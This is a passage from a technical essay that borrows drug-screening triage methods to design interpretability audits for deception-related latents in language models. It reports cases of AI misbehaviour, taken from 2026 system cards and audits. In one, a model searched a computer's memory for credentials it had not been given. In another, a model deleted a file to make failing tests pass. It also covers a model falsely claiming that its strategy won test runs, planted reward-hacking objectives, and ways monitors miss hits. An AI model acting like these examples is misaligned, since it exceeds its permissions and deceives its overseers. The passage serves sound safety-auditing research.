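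These frequent hitters included 6,941 groups of near-identical compounds, of which 5,065 contained no PAINS alert and no compound known to form aggregates. One group of three sulfonylpyrimidines, which nobody had flagged before, had hit rates of 9% to more than 13%. Some of these groups may have real effects on many targets, so a high hit rate justifies investigation but doesn't prove interference.

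A hit rate means little without the number of tests behind it. The AstraZeneca study therefore used a score based on the binomial distribution. If a compound has hit A of N screens, and the average hit rate is h, then

score = −log₁₀ P(X ≥ A), where P(X ≥ A) = Σ C(N, a) hᵃ (1 − h)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summed from a = A to N

P(X ≥ A) is the probability that a compound with an average hit rate would get at least A hits. The study flags a compound at a score of 2, a probability of 1%. It mistakenly describes this as a 1% chance that the compound is *not* an interferer. In a large library, many ordinary compounds will reach a score of 2 by luck.

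The hit-rate score cannot help with a compound that nobody has screened before. For such compounds, the AstraZeneca team trained a model to predict interference from chemical structure, using interference measured in the company's target-free assays. On compounds outside its training data, the model found 36% of the interferers, while the alerts found 4% in a similar comparison. Only 46% of the compounds the model flagged did interfere. The hit-rate score outperformed the model once compounds had been through about 10 screens for AlphaScreen and TR-FRET, or 30 for FRET.

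The measurements also show that interference can depend on the assay technology. One compound with a PAINS alert interfered with AlphaScreen but not with FRET or TR-FRET. Another compound with an alert interfered with FRET and TR-FRET but not with AlphaScreen, even though the alerts came from AlphaScreen.

### Flags for latents

No standard set of interference flags for latents seems to exist, so the flags below are a proposal. The thresholds are only starting points, except for the 10% figure, which researchers already use.

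| Flag | Measurement | Suspected explanation of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Active on many tokens | Active on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary text | A general signal, such as position in the text |
| Active on one token | At least 90% of total activation falls on a single token | Vocabulary |
| Position or format | Length, position and formatting predict its activation on neutral text | A difference in layout between the two sets of texts |
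| Promiscuous | A hit in many unrelated audits | A flaw that the audits share |

Latents that track formatting deserve a flag because formatting has already confounded a safety experiment. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differed in how often they ended in a bracket, among other formatting differences, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The team noticed the problem by looking at which latents separated the two sets, and then made the formatting uniform. An automated screen for harmful intent that used the original prompts could have ranked a latent for closing brackets near the top.

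The flags for frequency, single tokens and format resemble structural alerts because an auditor can calculate them without records of past audits. Each dictionary needs only one run over ordinary text. A simpler filter would search the labels for words such as "punctuation", much as the *AuditBench* pipeline has a language model discard merely grammatical latents. But such a filter will miss mislabeled punctuation latents.

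### A promiscuity score for latents

The binomial score applies to interpretability screens without modification. Suppose an auditor has run 20 screens for unrelated behaviours on a dictionary of 100,000 latents, and each screen returned the 200 top-ranked latents. If the lists were random, each latent would have a 0.2% chance of appearing on any given list, so h is 0.002.

| Lists that include the latent | Score | Latents expected to do at least this well by luck |
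|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | about 3,900 |
| 2 | 3.1 | about 74 |
| 3 | 5.1 | about 1 |

With the chemists' cut-off of 2, a latent needs only two appearances to be flagged, and about 74 latents would be flagged by chance. Raising the cut-off to 5 increases the requirement to three appearances and would reduce the number flagged by chance to about one.

The calculation assumes that the screens are independent, and Baell and Holloway's six screens show why this matters. Suppose the three screens that returned a latent all used the same set of honest texts, which happened to be short. Those three should then count as one screen, which leaves the latent with one hit in 18 screens and lowers its score from 5.1 to 1.5.

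The choice of behaviours matters even more. A real deception latent should appear in audits for hidden goals, deliberate underperformance and lying about test results, since all of these involve deception. Including these audits in the score would give real deception latents the worst scores. The auditor should calculate the score from behaviours unrelated to deception, such as a fondness for Italian food.

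A latent's record also applies to only one dictionary. Retraining produces different latents, so the auditor has no past results for them, just as a chemist has none for a library of untested compounds. A classifier might help. After running counter-screens on a few thousand latents, auditors could train it to predict failure from properties that exist in every dictionary, such as how often a latent is active and how its activation is spread over tokens. If it did no better than AstraZeneca's model, auditors could use it to decide which latents to test first, but not which to discard.

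### Latents that are active most of the time

The dense latents described earlier are a good test of these flags because researchers first treated them as defects. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents that were active more often tended to be harder to interpret, so they changed the training penalty to remove the most active ones.

Let fᵢ be the share of tokens on which latent i is active. The usual penalty for their type of dictionary is proportional to the sum of the fᵢ, so one latent that is active on 50% of tokens costs the same as five that are active on 10% each. The team added a term that grows with the square of fᵢ:

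penalty ∝ Σᵢ (fᵢ + fᵢ² / f₀)

With f₀ at 0.1, the penalty is now 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 for the single latent and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for the five latents together. The change largely eliminated the very active latents and made the dictionary's reconstructions only slightly worse.

The team doubted whether this was an improvement. The new penalty might split one uninterpretable latent into several that are active less often, since the numbers above favor such a split. None of the new latents would exceed the 10% threshold, so the flag would disappear but the problem would remain. The team also suggested that the very active latents might represent something meaningful that nobody had yet interpreted. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports this for at least some of them, including those that track position.

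A filter that discarded these latents as artifacts would therefore have been wrong about many of them. But the flag is still useful in a deception screen. Suppose a latent is active on 30% of tokens, and one token in 1,000 belongs to a deceptive statement. Even if the latent is active on every deceptive token, at least 299 of every 300 tokens that activate it are not part of a deceptive statement. So activity alone can't serve as an alarm, although unusually strong activity might.

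This flag would also catch one kind of true hit by mistake. If a model pursued a hidden goal all the time, a latent for that goal could be active on most of the tokens it writes. The auditor should therefore measure how often a latent is active on ordinary text in a version of the model from before the suspect training. A latent that is rarely active there but constantly active in the audited model deserves more attention.

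### When a flag should exclude a latent

Baell and Holloway designed their filters to help choose which compounds to buy. Excluding a good compound at that stage does little harm, because suppliers offer hundreds of thousands of others. In an audit, the dictionary may contain only one latent for a hidden goal, so excluding it could leave the auditor with no replacement.

A simple calculation shows when exclusion makes sense. If a share p of flagged latents are true hits, testing one latent costs c, and missing a true hit costs L, then testing is worthwhile when

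p × L > c

Suppose one flagged latent in 10,000 is a true hit and each test costs $10. Finding a true hit then costs $100,000 on average. A drug company with plenty of other hits might reasonably decline to pay that, but it would probably be well worth the money for a developer about to release a model that might have a hidden goal.

In a safety audit, a flag should normally lower a latent's priority without removing it from review, and sometimes it shouldn't even lower the priority. For example, a latent for a secret password should be active on a single token, so a filter that flags single-token latents would flag it too.

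An auditor can reasonably exclude a latent when a direct test has contradicted the claim about it. For example, if a latent's response to deceptive texts disappears once the auditor matches the texts for length, the auditor can drop it as a deception latent. That decision is based on an experiment on the latent itself rather than its resemblance to other latents. The auditor should drop only that claim, because the same latent may be a true hit for a different behaviour.

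Spot checks offer limited protection against excluding true hits. If an auditor excludes 10,000 flagged latents, retests 300 of them at random and finds no true hits, up to 1% of the excluded latents, or 100, could still be true hits at the usual 95% confidence level.

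## The order of tests: triage of a million latents

Running every counter-screen, intervention and replication on a million latents would take too many resources. Auditors therefore have to decide which tests come first and how many latents reach each one, as chemists do in every large screen.

### How drug screeners order their tests

*The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* (Dahlin and Walters, 2014) calls the sequence a *screening tree*. Statistical checks and structural filters usually come first, since they need only a computer. Repeat measurements, counter-screens and orthogonal assays follow. Only a few compounds reach the slowest steps, in which chemists buy fresh samples, purify them, and finally make the compound themselves to rule out an impurity. The exact order varies by project.

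*Development and Validation of a Novel Leishmania donovani Screening Cascade* proposes a typical sequence for finding drugs against a parasite that lives inside immune cells. The most realistic test uses infected cells, but it is slow. The cascade therefore starts with parasites grown on their own, which lets one scientist test 20,000 compounds a week. The hits are then measured for potency and tested on human liver cells to identify general poisons. Only the compounds that pass these steps are tested on infected cells.

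Published screens show how much each step can remove. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* describes a search through about 78,500 compounds for ones that keep two proteins apart in breast cancer cells. The search gave 439 hits, of which 198 (45%) passed a repeat of the same assay. In *A quantitative high-throughput screen identifies compounds that lower expression*, 1,439 compounds from the largest library reduced the activity of a gene linked to the nerve disease ALS. Removing those that harmed the cells left 757, and a luciferase counter-screen left 419.

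*Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* tested 4,809 compounds from its first screen in two assays side by side. Repeating the original assay confirmed 1,668 of them (35%), while an orthogonal assay confirmed 812 (17%). The orthogonal assay may also have been less sensitive, so the gap can't be taken as a count of false hits.

Chemists keep a record of the compounds they reject. Dahlin and Walters prefer to flag a suspect compound rather than discard it, and they add each new result to a file that covers the whole library, including the inactive compounds. The inactive compounds help them judge the hits. In a screen of 196,000 compounds that gave 470 hits, they were sceptical of one hit because all the other members of its family, even its close relatives, were inactive.

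Later researchers can use these records too. *Benchmarking Ligand-Based Virtual High-Throughput Screening with the PubChem Database* used both active and inactive compounds from a public database to test programs that predict activity. For a feature screen, the equivalent would be to save every latent's score instead of only the top 200, and a million scores take up a few megabytes.

Dahlin and Walters also advise teams to set strict decision points early and enforce them, because people who have spent months on a compound find it hard to drop.

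### From 10,079 hits to 82

In the earlier example, a first pass over a million latents found 80 of the 100 relevant ones, along with 9,999 false hits. Suppose the auditor now adds a counter-screen, an intervention test and replication in a second dictionary. The pass rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a safety screen, and the calculation assumes the tests' errors are independent.

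| Stage | True hits that pass | False hits that pass | True hits left | False hits left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Counter-screen | 90% | 20% | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Intervention test | 80% | 5% | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| Second dictionary | 90% | 30% | 52 | 30 | 63% |

Each added test multiplies the ratio of true to false hits by its pass rate for true hits divided by its pass rate for false ones. These factors are 4.5 for the counter-screen, 16 for the intervention test and 3 for the second dictionary. Their product is 216, so

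80 / 9,999 × 216 = 1.73 true hits for every false one

The four tests together lose 48 of the 100 relevant latents: 20 in the first pass, 8 in the counter-screen, 14 in the intervention test and 6 in the second-dictionary test. The loss could easily be larger, because dictionaries trained from different seeds often learn different latents. If only half of the 58 relevant latents that reach the last test had a counterpart in the second dictionary, 29 would survive instead of 52, and precision would fall to 49%.

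With independent errors, changing the order of the three tests doesn't change how many hits survive, because each test keeps a fixed share of what it receives. But it does change the cost. Suppose the counter-screen costs $1 per latent and the intervention test costs $10:

- With the counter-screen first, the auditor runs 10,079 counter-screens and 2,072 intervention tests, for about $30,800.
- With the intervention test first, the auditor runs 10,079 intervention tests and 564 counter-screens, for about $101,400.

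The general rule is simple to derive. Let test A cost a per latent and reject a share r of them, and let test B cost b and reject a share s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per latent, and running B first costs b + (1 − s)a. A should therefore go first if

a / r < b / s

The test with the lowest cost per rejected latent goes first. Here that is the counter-screen, at $1.26 per rejected latent, compared with $10.59 for the intervention test.

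Nearly all the compute for the second-dictionary test goes into training the dictionary, so checking 158 latents takes about as much compute as checking 10,000. Leaving this test until last lets the auditor skip the training if no latents of interest pass the earlier tests. An auditor who already has two dictionaries should compare them early, since the comparison then takes almost no extra compute.

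Expert review should come last. At an hour per latent, one person would need about two weeks to review the 82 survivors and about five years to review all 10,079 hits.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the 63% depends on each:

| Change | True hits left | False hits left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 30 | 63% |
| The counter-screen passes 40% of false hits instead of 20% | 52 | 60 | 46% |
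| The intervention test passes 15% instead of 5% | 52 | 90 | 37% |
| The dictionary has 10 relevant latents instead of 100 | 5 | 30 | 15% |
| 1% of the false hits share an artifact that passes every later test | 52 | 130 | 29% |
| 10% of the false hits share such an artifact | 52 | 1,027 | 5% |

Independence between the tests matters most because the calculation predicts that only 30 false hits will survive, so an artifact shared by 30 of the original 9,999 false hits would be enough to double that number. As with the two tests considered earlier, only a test that the artifact fails would remove them.

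The number of relevant latents also has a large effect, but the auditor can't change it. The auditor can partly control the pass rates through the design of the tests, though the rate for the intervention test is especially uncertain. In the persona study described earlier, 15% to 31% of random directions had some distinct and consistent effect. At 31%, the precision of the whole cascade would be 22%. For one specific odd output, the estimated rate for random directions was at most 0.54%, which would give a precision of 94%. An intervention should therefore test for the particular behaviour in the claim, not for any visible change.

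The null-model check for overlapping errors described earlier also works for the whole cascade. With the assumed rates, 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, so about 3 in every 1,000 null-model hits should survive. If 13 survive instead, the tests probably share a source of error.

### Estimating what the screen missed

Missed hits are much harder to count than false ones. The cascade rejected 999,918 latents, of which 48 are relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 rejected latents contains 0.05 relevant ones on average, and about 95% of such samples contain none. An auditor would have to examine about 62,000 rejected latents closely for a 95% chance of including even one relevant latent. If that examination wrongly accepted 1% of irrelevant latents, it would also produce about 620 new false hits.

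Sampling each stage separately works better for the later stages:

| Rejected by | Latents rejected | Relevant latents among them | Relevant latents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 989,921 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Counter-screen | 8,007 | 8 | 1 |
| Intervention test | 1,914 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Second dictionary | 76 | 6 | 76 |

An auditor could reasonably re-examine all 76 latents that failed only at the last stage, and perhaps several hundred of those that failed the intervention test, but only with a record of the rejected latents. No sample of practical size would recover the 20 lost in the first pass. Chemists have the same difficulty. The β-lactamase screen missed two inhibitors, which they found only by using a different method.

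Dahlin and Walters point out that judging a triage process rigorously would require complete knowledge of the system. Planted targets provide that knowledge for a few cases. A colleague trains known quirks into copies of the model, and the auditor runs the whole pipeline without knowing what they are. The share of quirks the auditor finds estimates the pipeline's recall.

The estimate is rough unless there are many targets. If the auditor finds 10 of 20, the estimated recall is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 27% to 73%. If the real audit then confirms 52 true hits, the best estimate of the total is 52 / 0.5 = 104, but that interval allows anything from about 71 to 191. Planted quirks may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the true total is higher.

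The cascade's recall of 52% also counts only features that have a latent in the dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary in the study had latents for only about 60% of them. If the dictionary covered deception-related features equally well, overall recall would be 0.6 × 0.52, or 31%. An estimate based on planted targets includes this loss, as long as the auditor counts a quirk with no latent as a miss.

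### Laboratory audits from 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's 2024 study was an early search for safety-relevant latents in a large commercial model. Its dictionaries had up to 34 million latents, some of which seemed to concern deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. In an intervention test, steering with several of these changed the model's behaviour. But the researchers found many of them by choosing prompts and looking at which latents were active. A search of this kind has no single threshold, so nobody can calculate how many latents would have looked relevant by chance. Anthropic warned against reading much into the mere existence of such latents.

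In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover this hidden objective in an audit. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

The audit was a positive control for a whole investigation, which most audits lack. It is weak evidence about dictionaries alone, because the teams could also search the training data and test the model's behaviour. It was also too small to estimate recall, because it had only one planted objective, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

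Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for persona latents in much the same order as the cascade. They ranked latents with a low-compute method, then ran steering tests with a cap on incoherent answers, and left interpretation for last. As a further check, they steered away from the "toxic persona" latent in the misaligned models, which were different from the model used in the first steering test.

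The weakest part was the initial comparison with the original GPT-4o, which lacked a control model trained on harmless answers. Vetter and colleagues later added that control. They replicated the approach on other models but couldn't replicate the individual latents, since each model needs its own dictionary. Wang and colleagues also knew in advance that their models were misaligned, whereas an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

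### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a screen of transcripts from the model's training. The team used contrasting texts to find latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. It then recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

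This threshold flags more transcripts the more latents the team used. One latent flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, but with 100 independent latents, about 63% of such transcripts would be flagged by at least one. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach a high maximum. The card doesn't report the number of latents or whether the team adjusted for length.

A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This step serves the same purpose as a counter-screen, though it sorts existing transcripts instead of creating texts to trigger the artifact. People reviewed the groups that looked most concerning.

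The steering results show how an intervention test could reject a true hit. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, and a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening and weakening this latent both made the searching less common. When it was strengthened, the model refused to continue more often, and when it was weakened, the model stuck to ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and strong strengthening reduced it.

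An auditor who tested only strong steering and expected more bad behaviour would have dropped such a latent, although it clearly affects what the model does. The auditor should therefore test several strengths in both directions and record any behaviour that appears in place of the expected one.

Anthropic reported more controls for awareness of being tested. It used a *verbalizer*, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, in either its text or its activations. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary use inside the company, the verbalizer found such awareness in only seven, or 0.3%. This rate is close to a noise floor, although Anthropic notes that spurious cases might be more common in high-stakes conversations. The team also steered with control directions made from pairs such as a train arriving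 and a train leaving. These directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant effects.

One case may be a missed hit. The model had to make failing tests pass without changing the test files, and it deleted a file. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned someone grading the work, but the team found no latents for this. Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small, but it also warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests. Without a third method, it is hard to tell whether the dictionary missed a real representation or the verbalizer produced a false hit.

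Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit that ran in the opposite direction, starting with transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. A Claude-based investigator read each transcript with the help of a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a written explanation, and looked for differences between the model's internal state and its words. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

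When auditors start from behaviour, every finding concerns something the model did, which reduces the resources they need. But this order can't reveal a hidden goal that hasn't shown in the model's behaviour, which is the case where auditors most need access to the internals.

The card's examples differ in how well other evidence supports them. In one, the model told a user that its new game strategy had won in its test runs, and the explanations described the claim as invented. The model had no tools for running code in that session, so a reader can confirm that the claim was false without looking at the activations. In the other, the explanations described a long conversation with a distressed user as a graded exercise. The only outside support came much later, when the model's visible reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a test.

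| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview, April | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Latents for a list of concepts | Transcripts flagged for behaviour |
| Size of the screen | Not reported | Not reported |
| Threshold | 99th percentile of a calibration set | Five-point rating, no cut-off reported |
| Noise floor | For awareness of testing only | Not reported |
| Counter-screen | Removal of reading and fiction | Not reported |
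| Intervention | Steering, with control directions for awareness of testing only | Not reported |
| Second method | Verbalizer and probes, but no second dictionary | Human review only |
| Planted targets | Not reported | Not reported |

Anthropic presents its April examples as case studies, and one well-documented case can be informative even without a known error rate. The missing entries matter more when someone concludes that a model is safe because the screen found nothing serious. Newer versions followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

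### A record for one hit

Drug researchers often leave out the same kind of information. Dahlin and Walters complain that papers mention triage only in passing, so readers can't judge how a team chose a compound. They recommend that journals ask for more detail.

A laboratory could do this for latents by writing a short record for each hit it reports. Below is a proposed record, with invented numbers, for a latent labelled "hiding a failed test". In the example, the model writes software and sometimes doesn't tell the user that a test has failed.

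| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Latent 417,203 in a dictionary of 1,000,000, trained on one middle layer of the release version |
| Texts | 2,000 answers that hide a failed test and 2,000 that report it, matched for length |
| Threshold | 4.5 standard errors, set in advance; 310 latents passed |
| Noise floor | With shuffled labels, 3 latents passed on average; in a random network, 95 passed |
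| Score of this latent | 7.2 standard errors in the screen, 5.9 on new texts |
| Interference flags | None; active on 0.3% of ordinary tokens |
| Counter-screens passed | Inactive when its favourite words appear in honest answers; active when the model rewords a dishonest answer |
| Counter-screen failed | Also active when the model reads about someone else hiding a failed test |
| Intervention | Suppressing it cut the rate of hidden failures from 40% to 31%; none of 50 other latents, at matched strength, changed the rate by more than 3 points |
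| Second method | A close match in a second dictionary; a probe on the raw activations, trained on texts from another source, also separated the two kinds of answer |
| Recall of the pipeline | Found 11 of 20 planted behaviours |
| Claim supported | In tasks like these, the latent is more active when the model hides a failed test, and suppressing it makes this somewhat less common |
| Claims not supported | That the latent is active only when the model is hiding something; that suppressing it makes the model honest; that the model has no other latents for hiding failures |

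The failed counter-screen stays in the record because it limits how people can use the latent. A monitor that relied on the latent would raise false alarms whenever the model read a news story about a cover-up of failed tests.
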